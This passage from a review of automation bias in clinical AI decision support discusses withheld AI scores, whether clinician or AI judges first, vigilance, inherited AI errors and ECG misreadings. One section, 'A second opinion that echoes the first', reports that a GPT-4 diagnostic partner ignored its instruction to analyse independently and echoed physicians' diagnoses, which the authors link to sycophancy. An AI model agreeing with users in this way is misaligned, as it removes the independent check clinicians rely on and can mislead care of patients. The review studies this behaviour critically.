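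The results only partly fit the idea that a missing score reassured doctors. A doctor who took it as an all-clear would presumably prescribe less in general, including fewer unnecessary treatments, so false positives should have fallen below the baseline of 40 percent. They were 41 percent, although the margins of error are wide enough to hide a fall. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly more difficult when the system withheld scores, which suggests that the message did not reassure everyone. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison with the baseline.

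Withholding wrong scores may work better for clinicians who are familiar with AI. Among the 78 who had used AI tools in their practice, it restored accuracy to the baseline of 61 percent and left false negatives only 2 points above baseline. Among the 181 who had not, accuracy recovered by only 3 of the 12 points lost, and false negatives remained 13 points above baseline. The experienced group included more physicians, but that probably doesn't explain its better recovery, because physicians overall recovered only 2 points, compared with 13 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced clinicians also tended to be older and were more often men.

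If the rise in false negatives is real, it is hard to blame on the AI's conclusions, because the clinicians did not see its conclusion about the disease they failed to treat. The interface is a more likely cause, and a different message might work better, such as "pneumonia not assessed, please check for it" instead of a notice that the model defers.

### Choosing what to withhold

A real system has to choose what to withhold without knowing the right answer. Jabbour and colleagues say that most evaluations of selective prediction have only simulated clinicians' responses. One such evaluation they cite is a 2023 study of "AI suppression" in diagnosing a torn anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. Forty clinicians in China read 200 MRI scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart.

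The AI raised clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. But in 132 of the 8,000 AI-assisted decisions, a clinician who had been right without AI was wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. These were almost half of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with AI. The AI was wrong in about 9 percent of the decisions. In those, clinicians were wrong about 23 percent of the time on their own and 33 percent with the AI's advice, so excess error was about 10 percentage points.

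The AI gave the risk of a tear as a number between 0 and 1. The investigators fitted a statistical model to predict whether the AI's diagnosis was more likely to correct a clinician's mistake or to cause one, based on this number, the clinician's specialty and training, and the difficulty of the scan. The diagnosis was more likely to help when the number was close to 0 or 1, and more likely to mislead when it was between about 0.10 and 0.88. The proposed system would therefore withhold the diagnosis in that range, which included 16 of the 200 scans.

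It makes sense for the rule to depend on the clinician as well as the AI. Advice that is right 85 percent of the time could help the study's non-specialists, who were right 79 percent of the time on their own. It offers much less to the knee specialists, who were right 96.5 percent of the time without it.

To estimate the effect, the investigators replaced the clinicians' AI-assisted answers on the 16 scans with the answers they had given without AI. The number of correct diagnoses lost to wrong advice fell from 132 to 77 (42 percent). Total mistakes fell much less, from 290 to 265 (about 9 percent), because clinicians had made many of their mistakes for other reasons and withholding the advice would also have prevented 27 corrections.

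Even that estimate is probably optimistic. The investigators chose the range and tested it on the same decisions, so the rule may work less well on new scans. They also assumed that clinicians would decide as they would without AI when its advice was hidden, which the later experiment calls into question. The assumption may be safer for a knee scan, where hiding the only diagnosis leaves no other scores to distract the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues cite an experiment in wildlife conservation in which withholding all of an AI's advice did reduce the harm from its errors.

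Some of the withheld advice was wrong so often that reversing it might have been better than withholding it. For numbers between about 0.05 and 0.53, the AI's diagnosis had been right only 25 percent of the time in earlier testing. If the AI was choosing only between a torn and an intact ligament, the opposite diagnosis would have been right 75 percent of the time. The screen showed the 25 percent figure beside the diagnosis, and the investigators had warned clinicians not to rely on such advice, but it still misled some of them. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

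The investigators call the algorithm's faulty conclusions the primary cause of automation bias, but they propose leaving the algorithm unchanged because they consider it cheaper and more efficient to change how people use it. These positions are compatible if "primary cause" means the source of an error, which isn't necessarily the easiest thing to change.

Software could also withhold advice that the doctor does not need. Cusacovich and colleagues studied simulated consultations in which doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses. In the hardest quarter of cases, AI raised the chance that the list included the right diagnosis by 44 percentage points. In the easiest quarter, it lowered that chance by 8 points. But these figures exaggerate the contrast, because the investigators counted a case as easy if doctors without AI had usually got it right. Some cases could count as easy because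 those doctors had been lucky, which would make the doctors with AI look worse by comparison.

### Who goes first

A hospital can delay AI advice until the clinician has made a judgement, instead of hiding it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing the advice before and after physicians made their own judgement. The 70 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, using a version of GPT-4 that the investigators had instructed to work as a diagnostic partner.

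In the AI-first group, physicians gave the AI the case at the start and had its analysis while they worked on their answers. In the clinician-first group, physicians answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise after reading its response. The AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with criticisms of each. Physicians in both groups could discuss the case with the AI.

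Average scores were 85 percent when the AI went first, 82 percent when the clinician went first and 75 percent with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it does not show that the two orders are equally good. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which were worth 4 of the 19 points, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

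No separate group worked without AI, so the 75 percent is the average score of the clinician-first group's initial answers. Some of that group's improvement may therefore have come from a second look at the case.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases as Goh and colleagues, whose physicians had gained little from an ordinary chatbot in 2024. The physicians' baseline scores and the AI's own scores were similar in the two trials, which suggests that the structured way of working made the difference. This favours the interface view, but the physicians' experience with AI also differed, as 32 percent in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later one.

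The investigators planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87 percent, well above the physicians' baseline. When advice is that good, whichever order makes physicians use it more will tend to produce higher scores. The trial therefore tests how useful each order is, not how well it protects physicians from wrong advice. The AI still made some mistakes, and one physician noticed that it had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F. In the clinician-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12. Some of those 12 may have been negative consultations.

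### A second opinion that echoes the first

In the clinician-first group, the AI received the physician's answers along with the case. It was supposed to form an independent opinion, and the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, quotes the instruction to analyse the case before considering anything the physician had written.

The AI did not reliably follow this instruction. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses with the physicians' initial ones in 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, and in 3 percent when it had seen only the case. For recommended next steps, the overlap was complete in 52 and 24 percent of cases, respectively.

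The human's first answer influenced the AI's, which is the reverse of the anchoring researchers usually worry about. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train models to give answers that people like. The trial ended in January 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

When the AI merely echoes the physician's suspicion, the physician loses the warning that a disagreement would have given. For example, if a physician wrongly suspects a blood clot in the lung and the AI lists a clot only because the physician mentioned it, the physician has a second opinion in favour of a clot but no new evidence.

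The echo also makes the two orders harder to compare, because the groups received advice of different quality. The AI-first group may have done better on final diagnoses and next steps because seeing the AI's analysis early made physicians more willing to use it, or because the analysis was better when no physician had influenced it. Software could prevent the problem by obtaining the AI's analysis before passing on the physician's answers, and then hiding the analysis until the physician has finished.

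An AI that listens to a consultation is harder to keep independent of the doctor. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the assistant's only input was the conversation between doctor and patient, and the simulated patients answered only the questions they were asked. If a doctor who suspected a chest infection never asked about a swollen leg, this possible sign of a clot would not reach the AI. Its suggestions also appeared throughout the consultation, so doctors had no separate stage to form their own view.

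### Requiring a first judgement

Clinicians can be made to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. On findings that experts usually agree about, when the AI was wrong, those who judged first were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who saw its results from the start. When the AI was right, those who judged first were right slightly less often, 94 percent of the time compared with 96.

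At these rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in this study was wrong on about 6 percent of all findings, so judging first would prevent about two mistakes per 1,000 findings and cause about 19. Only 19 radiologists completed the study, and differences of 2 and 4 points could be due to chance, so this calculation just illustrates the trade-off.

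The radiologists who judged first were protected mainly because they rarely changed their minds, revising their answers in only 5 percent of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

*The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors), offers an explanation for this kind of resistance. When advice arrives after a doctor has made a judgement, any contradiction is more obvious. Senior experts may feel that this threatens their professional identity, and may then defend their first judgement.

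Other experiments have had conflicting results about which order is better. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when the AI's advice came after their own initial diagnosis. These physicians were better at distinguishing correct from incorrect advice than those who saw it from the start, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. They also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. But the physicians in the experiment were thinking aloud, which may have made them consider the advice more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

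*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite in two experiments with simulated AI, one with 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans and one with 44 doctors reading electrocardiograms. Accuracy was higher when the AI's advice came first, even though it was wrong in 20 percent of the knee cases and 30 percent of the electrocardiograms. Both error rates are below the one-third threshold calculated from the veterinary study, so the results are consistent with that threshold, though the tasks were very different. The advice on the first five electrocardiograms was correct, which may have encouraged doctors to trust the AI on the rest.

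Judging first can also take longer, although the studies differ on how much. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray in either order. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinician-first group took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not significant. After the investigators excluded six physicians who had not fully followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and significant. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to the day of a doctor who saw 20 patients.

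The veterinary study gives little reason to expect much benefit from requiring a first judgement only for the most dangerous conditions, as a hospital might want to do. When the AI flagged a finding that was not critical, radiologists who saw its results from the start reported it 76 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings whichever order they used.

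## Changing the errors while the interface stays the same

Clinicians see fewer wrong answers when an AI withholds doubtful advice or becomes more accurate, and better accuracy requires no change to the screen. If wrong advice is the main cause, harm should fall along with the number of errors. But clinicians who rarely see an AI fail may stop checking it and accept a larger share of the remaining errors. Bernstein and colleagues similarly presume that radiologists who believe an AI is accurate would be more influenced by its mistakes.

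### How far acceptance would have to rise

Harm depends on the AI error rate multiplied by excess error, so if the error rate halves, harm stays the same only if excess error doubles. In the invented hospital, doctors misread 20 percent of the relevant scans without AI and 60 percent with wrong advice on screen A. Excess error would double from 40 to 80 points only if they misread every scan on which the AI was wrong. On screen B, they would have to misread 70 percent of those scans instead of 45 percent.

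Larger improvements in the AI are harder for lost vigilance to cancel. If the AI error rate fell from 10 to 2 percent, excess error from wrong advice would have to rise fivefold to offset the gain, which is impossible on either screen. Lost vigilance is a bigger threat where clinicians now catch most AI errors. If wrong advice adds only 5 points to the baseline error rate, slightly less checking could easily raise that to 10.

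Acceptance and excess error can also move in opposite directions. The errors that remain after an upgrade may be on scans that doctors also find difficult. Suppose doctors working alone would misread 50 percent of those scans, and wrong advice raises that to 70 percent. The share of wrong answers has risen from the original 60 percent to 70 percent, but excess error has fallen from 40 points to 20.

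### Reliability and vigilance

The worry about vigilance comes from aviation research. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* describes experiments where 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed low or high for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. When the share was constant, people were much worse at noticing the malfunctions the system missed. People may therefore check a predictable system less, even when it isn't especially accurate.

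These were omission errors, and the participants had other work to do. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A doctor with six patients waiting faces these competing demands, unlike a volunteer reading one scan at a time.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) used a simulation to test whether a more accurate AI reduces errors even though people rely on it more. The data on reliance came from three experiments in which 3,502 laypeople used an AI to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. When the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher, people agreed with it only about 2 points more often. In the simulation, raising the AI's accuracy never increased errors. An increase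 from 70 to 90 percent raised a novice nurse's reliance on the AI for complex tasks from about 88 to 94 percent, but errors still fell from 26.5 to 9.4 percent.

The simulation assumes that people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice, and Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity instead of measuring them. Predictions about speed dating also can't show how a nurse would behave after a year with a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

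Better evidence comes from radiologists who used two AI models of different accuracy. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to sort plaques (deposits in the neck arteries) into six categories. They worked from written MRI reports, first without AI and then with each language model. Two used the weaker model first, and two used the stronger one first. All the AI errors they saw were ones the models had actually made.

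| | Model's own error rate | Junior radiologists' error rate | Senior radiologists' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 38.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.5% | 16.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 made about a third fewer errors than Qwen3-8B. The junior radiologists made 27 percent fewer errors with DeepSeek-R1's help than with Qwen3-8B's, and the senior radiologists made 38 percent fewer. If greater reliability made them less careful, the effect was too small to cancel the benefit. The experiment had only four readers, though, and a few sessions may be too little time for vigilance to fade. The models' error rates also come from a larger set of reports than the radiologists read.

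### Repeating the AI's mistake

An AI's errors might be easier to catch if they follow a consistent pattern than if they are random, because people could learn the pattern. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with laypeople in a simulated diagnostic task. To diagnose an invented disease, participants judged whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. The AI was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on all ten that had a particular 40/60 mix of colours.

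These mistakes were easy to see. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those without AI misjudged an average of 0.7 of the ten images, and those with AI misjudged 2.2. In the second, with 199 people recruited online, the error rates on these images were 6 percent without AI and 35 percent with it. People also made more of these errors on the second half of the AI's mistakes than on the first. By then they had seen the AI fail repeatedly, but they had also seen it give many more correct answers, and some may have been tired.

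Vicente and Matute then removed the AI. People who had used it still misjudged 18 percent of the same kind of image, while those who had never had it misjudged 5 percent. The people who had used the AI were also more likely to give its favoured answer on new images that had no correct answer because they contained equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third experiment, people who started with the AI misjudged 37 percent of the critical images with it and 33 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Practising alone first did not protect the other group, whose error rate rose from 7 percent without the AI to 37 percent with its advice.

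If clinicians pick up an AI's mistakes in the same way, they would go on making them after a hospital corrected the software, and the formula leaves out that harm. But clinicians have years of training behind their judgements, while these participants had learned their rule minutes earlier.

The experiments also allow a rough comparison of error frequency. The AI was wrong on 17 percent of images in the second experiment and 25 percent in the third. In the third, 81 percent of people noticed mistakes, compared with 58 percent of those with AI in the second, but excess error was about 30 percentage points in both. More frequent errors made people more aware that the AI could fail but apparently no better at resisting its mistakes.

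A later experiment kept the AI's errors the same and changed what people were told about them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave 175 students the same task. They told some that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80 percent were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The three groups misjudged 13, 20 and 29 percent of the critical images. The only significant difference was between the first and last groups, in the second half of the AI's mistakes. The students given no figure followed the AI more, even though they later estimated its error rate at 22 percent, closer to the true 17 percent than either of the other groups' estimates. In a further experiment, people who received a general warning still made more errors than people without AI.

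The timing of errors may matter as well. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten images because, in some studies they cite, people who saw an AI fail at the start followed it less afterwards. Dratsch's mammography experiment also began with ten correct suggestions. However, in an experiment described in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, physicians accepted later suggestions just as readily whether the first ones were correct or incorrect.

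### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

People in these experiments never learned whether their diagnoses were right. Doctors sometimes do, and they might correct for an AI's mistakes once they see what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were useless because both kinds of patient responded in the same way. The drug worked in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, but had no effect in the second, which had 118. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's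 effectiveness for each kind of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Working drug, "high" label | Working drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
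| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The labels changed what the physicians did and believed. With the working drug, they withheld treatment from about ten more of the 30 "low" patients than of the 30 "high" patients. At the programmed recovery rates, that means about five fewer recoveries.

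It also makes the labels look accurate. On average, about 65 percent of the "high" patients would recover but only 48 percent of the "low" patients, because fewer "low" patients received the drug. A physician would have to compare treated patients with other treated patients to discover the mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the ratings was just as wide for the useless drug, which created no such difference in recovery.

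Sixty patients may also have been too few to show that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones. Recovery rates in groups that small would often differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance alone, so a physician who began with some trust in the AI could reasonably keep part of it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to an established classification can make sense when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease.

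The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. Some physicians may have reported the share of treated patients who recovered, about 70 percent, instead of the difference the drug made. That would explain the ratings of 69.5 and 67.6, but not the lower ratings for "low" patients, who recovered just as often after treatment. The AI also didn't cause the whole overestimate. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and no physician in the experiment saw patients without labels. The AI's labels account for the gap of about 20 points between ratings for the two kinds of patient.

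These results weaken the idea that frequent errors keep doctors alert. The AI's labels were no better than chance, and the physicians learned the outcome after every decision, but most of them continued to rely on the AI. An error can make a doctor more careful only if she recognises it. In a hospital, she may wait weeks for the outcome and never learn what would have happened under a different treatment.

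### False alarms in real heart tracings

Hospital records show how doctors handle an AI's real mistakes. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004), Bogun, Anh and colleagues re-examined 2,298 electrocardiograms on which a computer had reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and found that it was wrong on 19 percent of them. The mistakes affected 382 patients. For 92 of these (24 percent), the doctor who had ordered the test did not correct the computer's reading. Ninety patients had unnecessary further tests, and 39 received inappropriate treatment. The figures on false atrial fibrillation cited in *Black Box Warning* match those in this study.

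Two later studies found fewer computer errors but very different correction rates. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, reviewed tracings from 988 patients in Swedish primary care and found that 9 percent of the computer's diagnoses were wrong. Doctors had accepted 36 (47 percent) of the 77 wrong diagnoses for which their own interpretation was on file. Lindow and colleagues compare this with a Korean hospital study, *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012). It also found an error rate of 9 percent, but doctors left only 15 percent of the errors uncorrected.

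Errors were rarer in the Korean hospital, but its doctors missed a smaller share of them than the doctors Bogun and colleagues studied. If rarer errors made doctors much less vigilant, they should have missed a larger share. The hospitals used different software, so this is weak evidence against the vigilance prediction. The contrast between the Korean hospital and Swedish primary care fits the user view better, since the computers were wrong equally often but the doctors differed in their experience with heart tracings. In nine of the Swedish cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the computer every time.

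These figures don't measure excess error, because doctors might have misread some of the tracings without a computer. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues that included a baseline without the computer's report. When the computer was wrong, hospital residents interpreted 48 percent of tracings correctly with its report and 57 percent without it. Their error rate with the report was therefore 52 percent, but only 9 percentage points of that was excess error. The share of errors that were excess could be higher or lower in Swedish primary care, and we can't tell which from the records.

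Two of the three record studies also exclude most omission errors. Bogun et al. and Lindow et al. looked only at tracings on which the computer had reported an abnormal rhythm, so they couldn't count patients whose atrial fibrillation both the computer and the doctor had missed. In Bae et al., two cardiologists reread all 10,279 tracings, so they could also identify atrial fibrillation that the computer had missed.

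### Counting corrected and newly caused errors

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) counted both the mistakes that AI corrected and the ones it may have caused. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI that was right on 95 of the images. Of their 1,300 diagnoses, 384 changed from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong.

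In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the doctor's original, correct diagnosis, so its advice can't have caused the mistake. Yi and colleagues attribute these mistakes to doctors' ordinary inconsistency. In the other 13 negative consultations, the AI may have misled the doctor.

The doctors abandoned only thirteen correct judgements partly because the AI was wrong on just five images, which accounted for 65 of the 1,300 diagnoses. The published counts imply that the doctors were right at first on between 41 and 46 of those 65, so they abandoned about three in ten of these correct judgements. The British general practitioners in Goddard's experiment abandoned about a third of theirs, although the advice they received was wrong 30 percent of the time rather than 5 percent. The tasks were too different for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that doctors become much more gullible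 when errors are rare.

On the same five images, five diagnoses changed from wrong to right, so the net increase was eight mistakes out of 65, an excess error of about 12 percentage points. On the 95 images that the AI got right, the doctors corrected 379 mistakes and made 33 new ones.

The balance was less favourable for the most skilled doctors, who had fewer mistakes to correct. Professors corrected 48 and made 15 new ones, while senior residents corrected 155 and made 11. The benefit may also be smaller in a clinic, because Yi and colleagues excluded images on which two specialists disagreed, and these were probably the hardest. Every doctor also first saw the images without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

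### Why trial results do not give the harm in practice

As the formula implies, trials in which 30 to 50 percent of the advice is wrong inflate the total number of mistakes. If the ear-disease AI had been wrong on half the images, and the doctors had followed its wrong advice at the same rate, it would have caused 80 extra mistakes instead of eight.

Overall accuracy has the same problem. In a mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, the AI was right 73 percent of the time. Radiologists decided correctly in 78 percent of the cases the AI got right and 28 percent of those it got wrong, or about 65 percent overall. If the AI had been right 95 percent of the time, their overall accuracy would have risen to 75.5 percent with no change in their behaviour.

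This reweighting assumes that people respond the same way when errors are rare. In Dratsch's experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and Sánchez warns against applying its results directly to practice. The comparisons above suggest that responses don't change much between error rates of about 5 and 30 percent, but these comparisons are rough, and none lasted long enough to resemble years of daily use.

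Planted errors can also differ in kind from real ones. The heatmap trial by Jabbour and colleagues used a severely biased model, so it shows how far clinicians will follow a bad system, but not how often they would meet one. In practice, later checks can also correct a mistake. Of the 12 Swedish patients who wrongly received blood thinners, five later got the correct diagnosis at a follow-up visit or from the service that supervises these drugs. An experiment that ends with the first decision would count all 12 as equally harmed.

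However, high error rates aren't always artificial. In the simulated consultations run by Cusacovich and colleagues, the AI's own suggestions were wrong in 51 of the 140 cases in which doctors could see them. If a clinic used such a system on equally difficult cases, the system's error rate would fall within the range that researchers plant.

When a good system makes few errors, the harm can be real but almost impossible to detect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed 1,380 of them and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis. To look for automation bias, Tao and colleagues tested whether software could tell these specialists' notes from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. The software did little better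 than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions.

But the notes would look much the same if the chatbot usually reached the diagnosis that the specialist would have made alone. Suppose it was wrong for 5 percent of the 1,380 patients and its wrong advice raised the specialists' error rate by 12 points, as in the ear-disease study. That would add about eight wrong diagnoses, far too few to noticeably change the notes as a group. To find these errors, the investigators would have to identify the patients the chatbot got wrong and compare the specialists' diagnoses with those that other specialists made without seeing its report.
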